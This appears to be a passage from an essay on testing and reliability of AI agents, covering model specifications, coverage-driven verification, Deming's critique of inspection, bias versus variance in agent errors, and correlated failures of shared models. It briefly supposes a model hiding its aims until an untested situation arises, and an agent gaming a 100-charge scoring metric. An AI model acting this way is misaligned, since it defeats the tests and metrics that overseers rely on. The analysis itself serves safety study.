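In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its specification around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These changes move towards Byrnes's view that a specification should describe dispositions, although the firm safety limits remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The values also lack the tolerances an engineer would expect, since a value such as care has no stated acceptable failure rate.

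### Mapping what the tests have covered

Like developers of general-purpose AI, makers of self-driving cars cannot list every situation their systems will face. Many use coverage-driven verification, and an engineer who spent years introducing the method to that industry now proposes it for AI models. Testers choose the dimensions that seem to matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. They generate varied scenarios and record how often they have tested each combination and how often the car failed. Then they fill the gaps in coverage, retrain the system, refine the dimensions and repeat the process.

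Testing every combination is rarely possible. Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testers can instead cover all 375 pairs of values from different dimensions and choose the other values in each test at random.

For the refund agent, the dimensions might include the reason for the return and the number of days since delivery. If 4% of requests concern faulty goods and 5% arrive after day 30, a random sample of 2,000 will include only about four requests for faulty goods after day 30. A coverage map would show that gap, and testers could write 100 such requests. They would still need someone who knows consumer law to mark the answers, because the map doesn't show which answers are correct.

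For AI models, the engineer suggests dimensions such as the agent's role and the type of temptation it faces, for example profit or reputation. In a hypothetical example, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails only 0.5% of tests, but this low rate is weaker evidence than it looks because testers have run only 23% of the tests planned for that combination of role and temptation.

The engineer presents this as an argument by analogy, not a result, and regards tasks lasting months as the hardest case. Each decision by the research agent changes what it faces next, so the number of possible situations grows too fast to map. The method also works less well against an opponent, because a model that was hiding its aims might wait for a situation nobody had tested, which a car would not do. Incentives differ as well, because a serious crash can bankrupt a car company, and the engineer doubts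 that AI developers face comparable pressure.

### Deming's objection to inspection

Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* applies Deming's advice not to depend on inspection for quality to AI. It classes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluations and output filters as inspection. Inspectors see a tiny share of what a model does for hundreds of millions of users, and they cannot read the internal state that produced a bad answer. The article recommends that developers change that internal state, during training and while the model runs, to prevent failures from forming.

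The article also counts training on human ratings as inspection, which is doubtful because, although the ratings come after the output, developers use them to change the model, much as a manufacturer uses measurements to adjust a machine. The author's team is developing its own stabilisation method, but the article gives no test results for it. A commenter replied that safety-critical industries use layers of design, monitoring and oversight, and that nobody can assume quality from architecture alone.

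Deming's advice suits the refund agent, because the retailer knows how to design the system to prevent some failures, such as miscounted days and excessive payments. But nobody knows how to build good scientific judgment into the research agent. A developer who claimed to have done so would still need tests to show it, so giving up inspection would remove most of the available evidence.

### An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal

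Reducing variability removes only one part of an agent's error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula to separate the two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between runs. Suppose the correct refund is $40. One agent pays $30 half the time and $50 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Another always pays $50, so its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0. Both have an average squared error of 100. Averaging the amounts from four independent runs cuts the first agent's average squared error to 25 but leaves the second's at 100.

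Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and did not change bias. In tests of several models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

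That would be good news for people who want to reduce variability, since doing so can remove random errors. But the tests used tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink.

The research agent could easily have such an objective. Suppose the company scores each cathode by its capacity after 100 charges, and the agent learns to choose materials that do well for 100 charges but fail by the 300th. A weaker agent would sometimes choose a durable material by accident, and the variation between its runs might prompt someone to investigate. A stronger agent would choose short-lived materials every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its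 user does not share.

### One model in many organisations

A good model attracts many customers, so one error can reach all of them. Futurium points out that the first user and the hundred-millionth use the same model.

Suppose 100 retailers use AI for refunds, and any model has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious defect. If each retailer has its own model and the defects are independent, an average of one retailer a year has a problem, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all share one model, the average is the same, but each year there is a 99% chance that no retailer has a problem and a 1% chance that all 100 do at once. When that happens, customers cannot avoid the problem by shopping elsewhere, and every retailer needs extra staff in the same week.

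Sharing a model also has advantages. A supplier with 100 customers can fund more testing than any one of them could, the first retailer to notice a fault can warn the rest, and one repair helps them all. Retailers can limit the damage by writing their own gates, such as a check against their order records, which does not depend on the model. Keeping a second supplier in reserve gives only limited protection, because models from different companies share many errors.

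One of Byrnes's readers suggested that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they can outvote or police the rest, as institutions do with unreliable people. This works only to the extent that the AIs fail independently, and copies of one model often fail on the same inputs.

Scientists trust a result more after another laboratory has repeated it. Shared AI models weaken this safeguard. If both laboratories use the same model to design the experiment and analyse the data, the second may repeat the first one's mistake and report that the result holds.
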